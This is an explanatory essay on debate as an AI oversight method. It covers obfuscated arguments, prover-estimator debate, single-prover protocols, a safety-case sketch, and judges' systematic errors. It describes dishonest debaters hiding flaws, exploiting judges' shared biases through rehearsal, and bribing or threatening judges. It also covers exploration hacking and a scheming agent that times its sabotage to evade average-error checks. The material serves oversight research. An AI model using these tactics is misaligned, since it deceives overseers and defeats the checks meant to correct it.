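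A cleverer search wouldn't help much either. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for trees of this shape, assuming that the steps are independent and that the judge can only say whether a given step is right. A search with at least a 90% chance of reaching the correct verdict, whether or not the argument has an error, must check at least about 840,000 of the million steps. It needs so many checks because a single error makes the whole argument fail. If an argument failed only when at least 1% of its steps were wrong, 100 random checks would expose a failed argument at least 63% of the time.

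Alice is harder to catch because she doesn't know where the error is either. Questioning saved copies of her doesn't help, because they can all truthfully answer that any given step is probably right. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activity, which they expected to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Here, Bob might learn from Alice's internal activity that she knows F is false, which he knew already, but he could not learn which step is false.

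The logical version is too crude to fool a person. If Alice let A be a statement about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, no judge would accept "if that digit is even, then the bridge is safe". Barnes and Christiano therefore described a recipe for ordinary subjects. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. She argues for the subclaim, argues that it implies her answer, and repeats the process. Eventually, she is either defending something true or has collected so many relevant falsehoods that her conclusion is easy to defend.

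### The physics arguments

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this recipe worked for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Barnes and Christiano drew each argument as a tree. The question at the top has an honest answer and a dishonest one, and the dishonest answers to the smaller questions below it are supposed to jointly imply the dishonest answer above. The argument has a flaw wherever a dishonest answer doesn't follow from those below it, or wherever the dishonest answer to a small question is obviously worse than the honest one. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every question. At the early branches, it wasn't clear which half contained the flaw.

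Barnes and Christiano also drew partial trees for correct answers, and these were long and fragile too. Some already had about 30 questions when less than half the tree was complete. At the bottom, where the judge would have to decide, the debaters barely disagreed. Where they differed most, one was almost certain of an answer and the other gave it a 96% chance. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Small doubts matter because they compound over many steps. If an argument needs 30 independent steps to be right and each has a 96% chance, the whole argument has only a 29% chance. At 99% per step, that rises to 74%.

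This work doesn't show how often the strategy would succeed. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the strategy by experiment. They had made up some of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". Some dishonest debaters used such arguments in free-text debates, but they had so many other tricks that it was unclear how much this one helped.

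*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats the problem as more than theoretical because it emerged naturally in these human debates, and suggests that debaters are likely to use obfuscation in some settings. The debates show that people can stumble on the strategy while trying to win. They provide little evidence about how often AI debaters would learn it, because the people involved were looking for weaknesses in the rules and built the example trees themselves.

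### From PSPACE to MA

If the debaters have limited computing power, the guarantee from complexity theory shrinks from PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination, to roughly the class *MA*. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur is a polynomial-time verifier who can toss coins, and he reads the proof and decides whether to accept it. A problem is in MA if two things are true:

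- When the answer is yes, Merlin can write a proof that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with probability at most 1/3.

Arthur can make the chance of error tiny by repeating his check with new coin tosses. MA contains all of NP, since Arthur doesn't have to use his coins. It lies within PSPACE, which theorists expect to be much larger.

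Barnes and Christiano argued for this limit by analogy and did not prove it. If an honest debater has no special insight into where errors are, it can vouch for an argument only if it could find an error by searching. So either the argument is short enough to read through, or it fails only if it contains many errors, so random checks would find one. In both cases, the debater could write out the whole argument for a verifier like Arthur. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that if developers have the resources to check that many steps, they don't need an elaborate debate. Instead, both debaters can write out their complete arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look for flaws.

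Debate could still help people verify arguments too long for them to read unaided, but only if those arguments are small compared with the computation available in training.

Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps. A person can't judge any of these steps directly, but the system could break each one into 1,000 smaller steps that a person can judge, so a full explanation would take a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice explains only that one, for a total of 2,000. This works only if Bob knows which step to pick. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the case where the debaters don't know the answers to some of the questions that arise. Alice can then give answers of which exactly one is wrong, without knowing which, and Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the explanation back to a million steps.

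Barnes and Christiano thought this had caused serious problems in the human debates, because experts often know things they can't prove to a layperson. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, a 90% convincing argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their arguments, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than because they can derive them from anything simpler.

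AI systems learn from experience too. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that worked well throughout a model's training. In theory, the model could defend the rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge whichever figure was false, as in the prime-counting game. But a reasonably efficient model won't have kept those records, so neither debater can say which figure is wrong. Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped, and that supervising this kind of knowledge would require an additional method.

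To rely on debate in their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues needed to claim that a debate gives nearly the same result as a much longer process that would examine the whole argument. They called obfuscated arguments the primary way this claim could fail, since the longer process would find the error and the debate might not.

### Who saw the problem coming?

Irving and colleagues, who thought of debate as an interactive proof, had noticed this difficulty by 2018. They knew that their theorem relied on unlimited computing power, and they imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. They wondered whether a debater could make a statement that looked logical but had a hidden flaw that the other debater wouldn't point out.

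Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with pointing out, several years earlier, that debate might fail when optimal play takes more computation than the debaters have. They claimed only one new observation, that in ordinary-language debates between people, a dishonest debater can often create such a situation while appearing to play honestly. Before that, one could have believed the failure was limited to cryptography and other problems known to be hard to compute.

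The proof comparison therefore did well on two of the tests for a useful prediction. It identified the failure in advance, and it implied that the failure should not occur when the honest debater has the resources to find the error. But it did not predict how common the failure would be, and the evidence that it might be general came from human debates about physics.

The trial comparison suggested a different problem. In a long fraud trial, people usually worry that jurors will lose track of the accounts. An accountant may need months to find the false entries, but can normally point to them by the time of the trial. In the mock trials with opposing experts, the critical expert could also describe the flaw. Someone relying on the trial comparison would therefore try to help the juror with clearer explanations or more time, but neither would help when the expert can't identify a specific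 error.

Courts face a similar problem before trial, when each side has to hand over documents. A company can bury one damaging letter among millions of harmless pages, and its opponents may run out of money before they find it. But somebody at the company may remember the letter, and a lawyer can question that person under oath. In an obfuscated argument, however, neither side knows where the error is. Mathematics offers a better precedent, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, as Barnes and Christiano noted.

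### Would such arguments look suspicious?

A judge might be able to recognize an obfuscated argument because it doesn't reflect how the debater reached its opinion. Barnes and Christiano replied that honest debaters can't always present their real reasons either. An honest debater who relied on an intuition or a shortcut has to justify it to the judge or build a longer argument without it. Length and dependence on every step don't distinguish obfuscated arguments either, because the honest physics arguments had both features.

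A reader proposed that the honest debater open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is the suspicious kind. The response was that this was the obvious next thing to try, but that the honest debater probably couldn't explain the suspicion. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to prove it. Barnes told Filan that she could sometimes sense this herself in mechanics, where she would wonder why someone had avoided a simpler argument about energy, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge will usually be in that second position, and an argument only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge.

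### Might they be rare?

To hide an error well, a dishonest debater has to spread suspicion evenly over many steps. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observed that this is easy with prime factors but might often be difficult, perhaps in ways that researchers could identify in advance. Even someone who has learned a language only from texts in that language, and then lies about how to translate it, might struggle to avoid contradicting themselves.

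The reply distinguished weak cases from severe ones. Weak cases are probably common. For example, if Alice is asked for the best design for something, she may offer the best one she has found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can win if he has more time, so developers can test the answer by seeing whether the result changes when the other debater gets the extra time. Factoring is a severe case because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide that a little extra time doesn't help. It is unclear how many practical questions have gaps like this.

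If severe cases are limited to particular kinds of problem, Bob might be able to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she can't have. For factoring, the post suggests that Bob multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, Bob can prove it wrong because he knows the factors.

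This requires Bob to make problems that have a known solution and that Alice can't distinguish from the real one. The post gives a counterexample based on the puzzles some cryptocurrencies use, where making a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. A reader pointed out that Alice's copy could also answer "I don't know". This would count against her original claim only if the two problems were about equally hard, and according to the reply, the researchers had no useful way to state that requirement in general. A later proposal, prover-estimator debate, doesn't need planted problems because Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's claims instead of naming the false one.

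## Do newer proofs protect the honest debater?

The 2018 theorem assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power, and a debater without it can lose to obfuscated arguments. Since 2023, theorists have proved guarantees for debaters with realistic limits. Each guarantee covers fewer kinds of argument than the original theorem, and most exclude the long, fragile arguments that caused the problem.

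### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater does little more work than the computation under debate requires, and the judge does far less. The honest debater must still be able to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so someone has to check every passage, but no company can pay lawyers to read thousands of long drafts during training. The proof treats human judgement as an oracle that both the debaters and the judge can consult. Debaters consult it by predicting what a person would say, while a real person answers the judge's questions, so only those questions take up human time.

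In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. For a million steps, that is tens of millions of operations, compared with about 2⁵⁰⁰ for counting large primes. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

Alice cannot hide an error this way, because Bob has time to check every step. If she claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below some number, she has to write out the divisions that prove it, which she can't do.

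People often disagree, so a second protocol treats each human answer as a matter of chance. Suppose the task is to review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For each judgement:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in the study, say 75%.
2. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number. If the result is at most 0.75, they record a flaw.
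3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

The sum is random as long as one debater picks its number honestly. This solves the problem of the gambler who wins 100 tosses in a row, because Alice can no longer choose the outcome of each toss.

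Small errors in Alice's probabilities can still add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if 1,000 judgements are all "yes". If each is certain to be "yes" but Alice gives it a probability of 99.9%, the plan's chance of going ahead falls from 100% to 37%, and K is about 1,000. If the plan instead follows one of the 1,000 judgements, chosen at random, the chance falls only to 99.9%, and K is about 1.

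The number of human judgements grows with K², so for the first plan the protocol needs more of them than asking all 1,000 questions would. Even a constant number can be large. With K equal to 1, by the published formula, settling a single dispute takes roughly 20 million human answers. The constants are different in a version that the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean.

The proof also assumes that a person with enough time could check the whole computation by reading it. That excludes conclusions an AI system reaches through intuitions it can't explain. Barnes and Christiano thought such intuitions had caused many of the problems in the human debates. The assumption also removes the main attraction of the 2018 game, which is that debaters explain only the part they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* points out that a programmer would have to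 document every piece of the code fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

*Prover-estimator debate*, which the same three researchers published in 2025, brings back the single path through a large argument. Bob now only has to say how likely each step is to be right, instead of which step is wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives her answer.
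2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Together, these imply a probability for the original claim.
4. If the implied probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
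5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with larger rewards.
6. At the last level, the judge rules on the chosen subclaim, and Alice wins or loses the difference between the ruling and Bob's probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that a bridge is safe because the load calculation and the steel test are both right. Bob lies and gives her claim 20%. He can keep his story consistent by giving each subclaim 60% and saying that there is an 80% chance that exactly one of them is right. But the judge will then find that a subclaim he put at 60% is true. If he tells the truth about the subclaims instead, they imply 100% for the claim he put at 20%. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for the three stages, Alice earns on average:

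| Stage | Bob is honest throughout | Bob lies throughout | Bob lies, then is honest about the subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening (weight 1/4) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Subclaims (weight 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Judge's ruling (weight 1) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

By lying, Bob saves 0.20 at the start but loses 0.40 later. The rewards grow from stage to stage so that he loses more when Alice catches him than he saved earlier.

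Now suppose Alice is lying and splits her false claim into 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older game, Bob would have to guess. In the newer game, he gives each subclaim a 99.9% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which fits his view that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and tells the judge that 99.9% is too low, she gains nothing on average, because she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other.

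The general proof relies on *computational indistinguishability*, which means that no test within a given computing budget can tell two sources of answers apart. Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice, on average, cannot distinguish answers drawn using them from the true answers. She could exploit an error she found, but undetected errors gain her almost nothing.

To show that such probabilities exist, the proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test built from Alice's abilities can distinguish his answers from the truth, the proof adjusts his probabilities to counter that test, then repeats the process. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

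Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him. The computing power he needs grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of 2q, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is about a million for 10 subclaims and a trillion for 20, so Alice would have to spread an argument with 1,000 parts over several rounds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still pick the wrong side on a particular question.

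### What does stability exclude?

The protocol removes the reward for obfuscation, but it rewards an honest prover properly only if her argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims cause an error of at most ρε in the probability of the claim, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

The bridge argument has a ρ of 2, because Bob could be wrong about the bridge by 80 percentage points while being off by only 40 on each subclaim. If 1,000 subclaims all have to be true, ρ is 1,000. Bob can then completely deny a true conclusion while giving each subclaim a probability of 99.9%, and he would give the same answers if Alice were lying. An honest Alice catches him but earns only 0.001.

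Larger rewards at later stages could make up for this, but they would have to grow a thousandfold at each level. The opening reward, the only one that depends directly on Alice's answer, would then be negligible. Even with tenfold growth and five rounds of splitting, it would be a millionth of the final reward, and training would have to detect it among much larger random gains and losses.

Stability therefore excludes most long arguments that depend on every step, including many mathematical proofs and probably the physics arguments of 2020. It suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. When scientists combine the results of many studies, they test for something similar by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

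Replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence can sometimes make an unstable argument stable. If three independent pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. But if all three come from the same source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is still right only 90% of the time. The protocol cannot check whether evidence is independent. Without voting, an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, since a dishonest prover still gains nothing from it. Wrongly assuming that the evidence in a vote is independent undermines safety as well.

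In legal terms, prover-estimator debate places the burden of proof on Alice. If she offers a fragile argument and Bob can't say what is wrong with it, she still earns little. This protects the judge from false claims, but it also means some true claims can't win.

### How much should this change minds?

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the word "avoiding" in the title a little misleading. She had never denied that developers could protect themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but her concern was how to tell such arguments from honest ones that look the same. She did not think the new protocol solved her original examples.

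A defender of the protocol replied that she may already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the ability to win with a true claim. But he thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. Another reply argued that how quickly the debate produces evidence about who is lying matters, rather than stability alone, because a fragile argument may still be manageable if it is short.

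These positions are compatible. Before 2025, it was reasonable to fear that any debate following a single path would reward obfuscation. The new proof removes that fear for debaters who play as it requires. But a developer can't learn from it how many of the questions she cares about have stable arguments, as its inventors acknowledge.

Both sides wanted experiments to settle this. One suggestion was to have debaters argue over whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only they can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence that a proof is natural.

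### The first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover had to defend a claim that one of the answers was correct. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. To reduce noise, the judge checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

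Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned from its *Brier score* after each iteration. This score is the squared difference between the estimator's probability and the correct answer (1 or 0). The prover learned by reinforcement every fifth iteration, so it had about 20 updates.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover barely changed from its starting model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%.

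Guan and Hou concluded that the failure was structural, because current training methods cannot learn from the rewards that work in theory. The evidence better supports their other statement, that the results do not refute the protocol. The prover hardly changed, so the results do not show what it would learn from the rewards, and models this small struggled to split a claim sensibly. The estimator also learned from correct labels for the subclaims, while in the theoretical game its reward is the opposite of the prover's.

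The experiment did not test obfuscation either, because the debates were short and none of the arguments contained a deliberately hidden flaw. It does show that implementing the rules is not enough, and that a developer should first make sure the judge's rulings are reliable and the subclaims make sense. Guan and Hou recommend doing both before any joint training.

### Can a single prover be enough?

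Debate needs two systems of similar ability that have a reason to oppose each other. *How to Avoid Debate* replaces them with a single prover, as in classical interactive proofs. The classical theorem for one prover fails when steps of the computation depend on human judgement, because its proof needs an exact mathematical description of each step.

Suppose a result depends on whether the number of "yes" answers humans give to a million questions is odd or even. A dishonest prover can reverse the result by changing one answer, which a limited number of random checks would almost certainly miss. In a debate, Bob can point to the altered answer. Theorists have proved that no efficient single-prover protocol can work for every computation that consults an oracle, so any such protocol has to restrict the problem.

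One restriction is that the computation must be *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If more than 1% of the answers must be wrong to change the output, 300 random checks will catch a cheating prover at least 95% of the time. The verifier also has to prevent the prover from inventing answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. In the most efficient version, the prover first commits to its full list of questions and answers by sending a short digital fingerprint of the list. It then proves that the list leads to the claimed output, and the verifier checks a random sample against the oracle. This version is secure only against provers restricted to polynomial time. Other versions are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but need more questions if some questions depend on earlier answers.

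The other restriction is that the oracle's answers must follow a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula built from additions and multiplications with only small powers. A false version must differ from the true one almost everywhere, so the verifier can catch nearly any cheating prover with one random question. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. A database can be converted into this form, so the method could verify a computation that uses a fixed copy of the web. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this structure.

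Requiring robustness excludes much the same arguments as requiring stability. If one wrong answer can reverse the conclusion, a single prover can hide that answer from random checks, and a prover in prover-estimator debate can't get proper credit for being right. Requiring robustness seems reasonable when people supply the answers, since a conclusion that depends on all of a thousand human judgements is hard to trust anyway. Developers could make more computations robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, although this helps only if the mistakes differ each time.

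### When the verifier is a person

In all these protocols, the verifier is an algorithm, and the human answers it consults define what is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026), the verifier is instead a user who can make mistakes when checking. The user questions one model about one claim, as in consultancy, but the model's arguments count only if they pass a check.

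The running example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. She draws one requirement at random, gets the relevant entries from the model, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if she finds a conflict, and otherwise has a little more evidence for it.

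How much more depends on two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a correctly performed check would pass a false claim. With 20 requirements and one conflict, q is 95%. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that she performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after every pass. If she accepts only once the score reaches 20, her chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%. This holds whatever the model outputs and whenever she stops, even if the checks aren't independent.

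If she never makes a mistake, she needs 59 passes. If she performs 90% of checks correctly, she needs 66. Her mistakes affect true claims more, because a single mistaken failure ends the review. Even if the model always answers well, the chance that she performs all 66 checks correctly can be as low as 0.1%. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is then no higher, although some botched checks would pass anyway. If she performs 99.9% of checks correctly, she needs 59 passes and the guaranteed chance rises to 94%.

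She could also have checked all 20 requirements once, which would have been far less work. Random checks save work when a false claim fails a large share of the possible checks, but not when a single flaw is enough to make the claim false. For instance, to test whether one table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such tests if the person makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show that, for assumed levels of effort and difficulty, five small checks like this can be reliable enough when one attempt at the full multiplication is not.

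Their experiments used a second model in place of the person. On two sets of difficult exam questions, the answers this model accepted without asking for a revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The second model also rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the first model to defend. These results do not show how reliably people perform such checks, which the theory takes as given.

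### What must hold beyond the theorems?

The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows how much a developer would have to establish even if prover-estimator debate works as intended. A summary of the sketch by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work. After it sends back a paper, the company resets the data centre.

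The developer has to defend four claims:

| Claim | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play almost optimally | A proof that efficient strategies exist, and signs that training has levelled off | Evidence that they are not avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| Debaters who play this well rarely give wrong answers | Theorems about the protocol | Evidence that arguments are stable and human judgements good enough |
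| The error rate stays low in use | Continued debate and retraining | A method for settings where retraining comes too late |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster | Isolation, resets and a narrow range of tasks | A credible estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide, and its training would still look finished. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. UK AISI does not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and calls this a major gap.

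The second claim depends on more than stability. Some truths that people or models learned from many examples may have no step-by-step argument to support them. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so Alice could defend a falsehood by using a word in different senses in different subclaims. The judge's random errors should average out during training, but systematic errors will not.

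For the fourth claim, the sketch treats every remaining error as if a highly competent schemer had chosen it. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of at least ten in one run would be about one in nine million. But an agent that took ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others would have the same average error rate and could sabotage 10% of its papers. Theorems about average error do not rule this out, so the sketch adds a separate check, in which the company accepts a paper only if it survives several debates about whether it contains false claims.

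All of this applies to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. If a single action could cause a catastrophe, retraining afterwards would be too late, and the third and fourth claims would both fail.

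## What happens when the judge makes mistakes?

The 2023 and 2025 protocols can handle a judge whose answers vary at random, but they protect much less against systematic errors. A debater can learn which conditions cause these errors and create those conditions.

### Why do some errors average out?

Suppose eleven people judge the same debate. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will then be right about 92% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that one answer is objectively correct and that each juror independently picks it with a probability above one half (*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, 2026). Under those assumptions, larger juries are more accurate.

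Now suppose the judges have the same average accuracy but share a bias. In four debates out of five, each judge is right 80% of the time. In the fifth, the false answer matches a popular misconception, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. The majority of eleven is then right in 99% of the ordinary debates but only 8% of the others, or about 81% overall. A panel of 1,001 would do no better, because it would get nearly all the ordinary debates right and nearly all the others wrong. Even 81% is right only if the topics come up at random, and a debater who can steer the dispute towards the misconception will do so.

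Rehearsal makes systematic errors even more dangerous. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of misleading arguments, and a liar can test 500 unrelated ones in advance on a model that predicts her verdicts. If her errors are random, rehearsal is useless, because an argument that fools her once has only a 1% chance of fooling her again. If they are systematic, the liar needs just one argument that works, and the chance of finding one among the 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Training can have a similar effect without any deliberate search. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

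A panel helps against rehearsal only if its members have different weak spots. In this table, each judge's own weak spot covers 1% of arguments, panels decide by majority, and the liar has 500 tries:

| Judges | Arguments that fool the majority | Chance that at least one of 500 works |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1% | 99.3% |
| Three judges with the same weak spot | 1% | 99.3% |
| Three judges with unrelated weak spots | 0.03% | 14% |
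| Three judges with unrelated weak spots and a further 0.1% in common | 0.13% | 48% |

In the last row, the shared weak spot causes most of the errors, although it is a tenth the size of the separate ones. UK AISI's research agenda describes human biases as highly correlated across judges and over time, so real panels probably have a shared weak spot. More tries also help the liar. With 10,000 tries, even three judges with unrelated weak spots would accept at least one bad argument 95% of the time.

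### Is there a threshold for judges?

Irving and colleagues worried about false claims that the judge already believes. Refuting such a claim may require premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. In case people don't judge well enough for debate to work, Irving and colleagues suggested using majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or identifying the questions people cannot judge well.

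In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell described debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who changes her mind when someone points out the bias could end up with unbiased debates, but if she likes hearing her prejudices confirmed, the debates could become more prejudiced than she is, because both debaters are competing to please her. Irving and Askell expected debate to work for judges above some threshold of quality and fail for those below it, but they called this model "only intuition".

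When judges' errors are random, adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate if each is right more than 50% of the time, and less accurate if each is right less often than that. Systematic errors have no such threshold. The judge in the prime-counting example classified 15 of 16 numbers correctly and still got the total wrong every time. Another judge might make many more mistakes but do little harm because no debater can exploit them.

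Judging ability also has several components. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement, limited attention and limited expertise. A short debate might suit a judge who tires easily but leave out the explanation a non-expert judge needs.

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits is a small example of debate removing many errors while concentrating the rest. Compared with showing the judge random pixels, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were scattered among the digits, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

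Irving and colleagues thought their rules had probably caused this error. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not point to the empty space that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. If so, changing the rules would have fixed an error that looked like the judge's fault.

Before each move, the players also simulated 10,000 continuations of the debate using the judge itself. The experimenters tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest player had the same access to the judge, which may be why honesty still did well. A liar who knew the judge's weaknesses better than the honest player did would be more dangerous.

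In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey compared such a weakness to a software bug. They also suggested that debaters might try to bribe or threaten the judge. These promises and threats could work even if the debaters couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believed they could.

### Does debate correct people's beliefs?

Early studies with people mostly avoided the problem of prior beliefs. Michael and colleagues had people argue about a text that the judge could not read, and let them show her quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which nobody argued for the other answer. Many errors in consultancy occurred because, without an opponent, important evidence never came up. Judges in debates were expected to penalise lies that the opponent exposed, but with some leniency, since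 the debaters were not playing optimally.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used language models as debaters and examined the cause of each wrong verdict by a human judge. In debate, the main cause was that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. In consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, the judge had usually failed to extract the key evidence. A judge who hears no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Accuracy also varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy.

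These results are encouraging, but judges who have never seen a text have little reason to prefer one answer before the debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, using human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about the disease. Debate outperformed consultancy by 10% overall. Accuracy rose by 15.2% among mainstream judges and by 4.7% among sceptics, so debate helped even judges who started out wrong, though it helped them less.

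In October 2026, María Victoria Carro and colleagues published the largest test of prior beliefs, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s only promoted exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

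About half the participants began with the true general belief and half with the false one. Each participant picked one of two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Some of the 16-point gain may be due to the debate group's low starting point. If people are partly guessing, a group that starts below 50% will tend to do better the second time even if it learns nothing. The difference between the groups afterwards, about nine points, may therefore be a better estimate of the benefit of having an opponent. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

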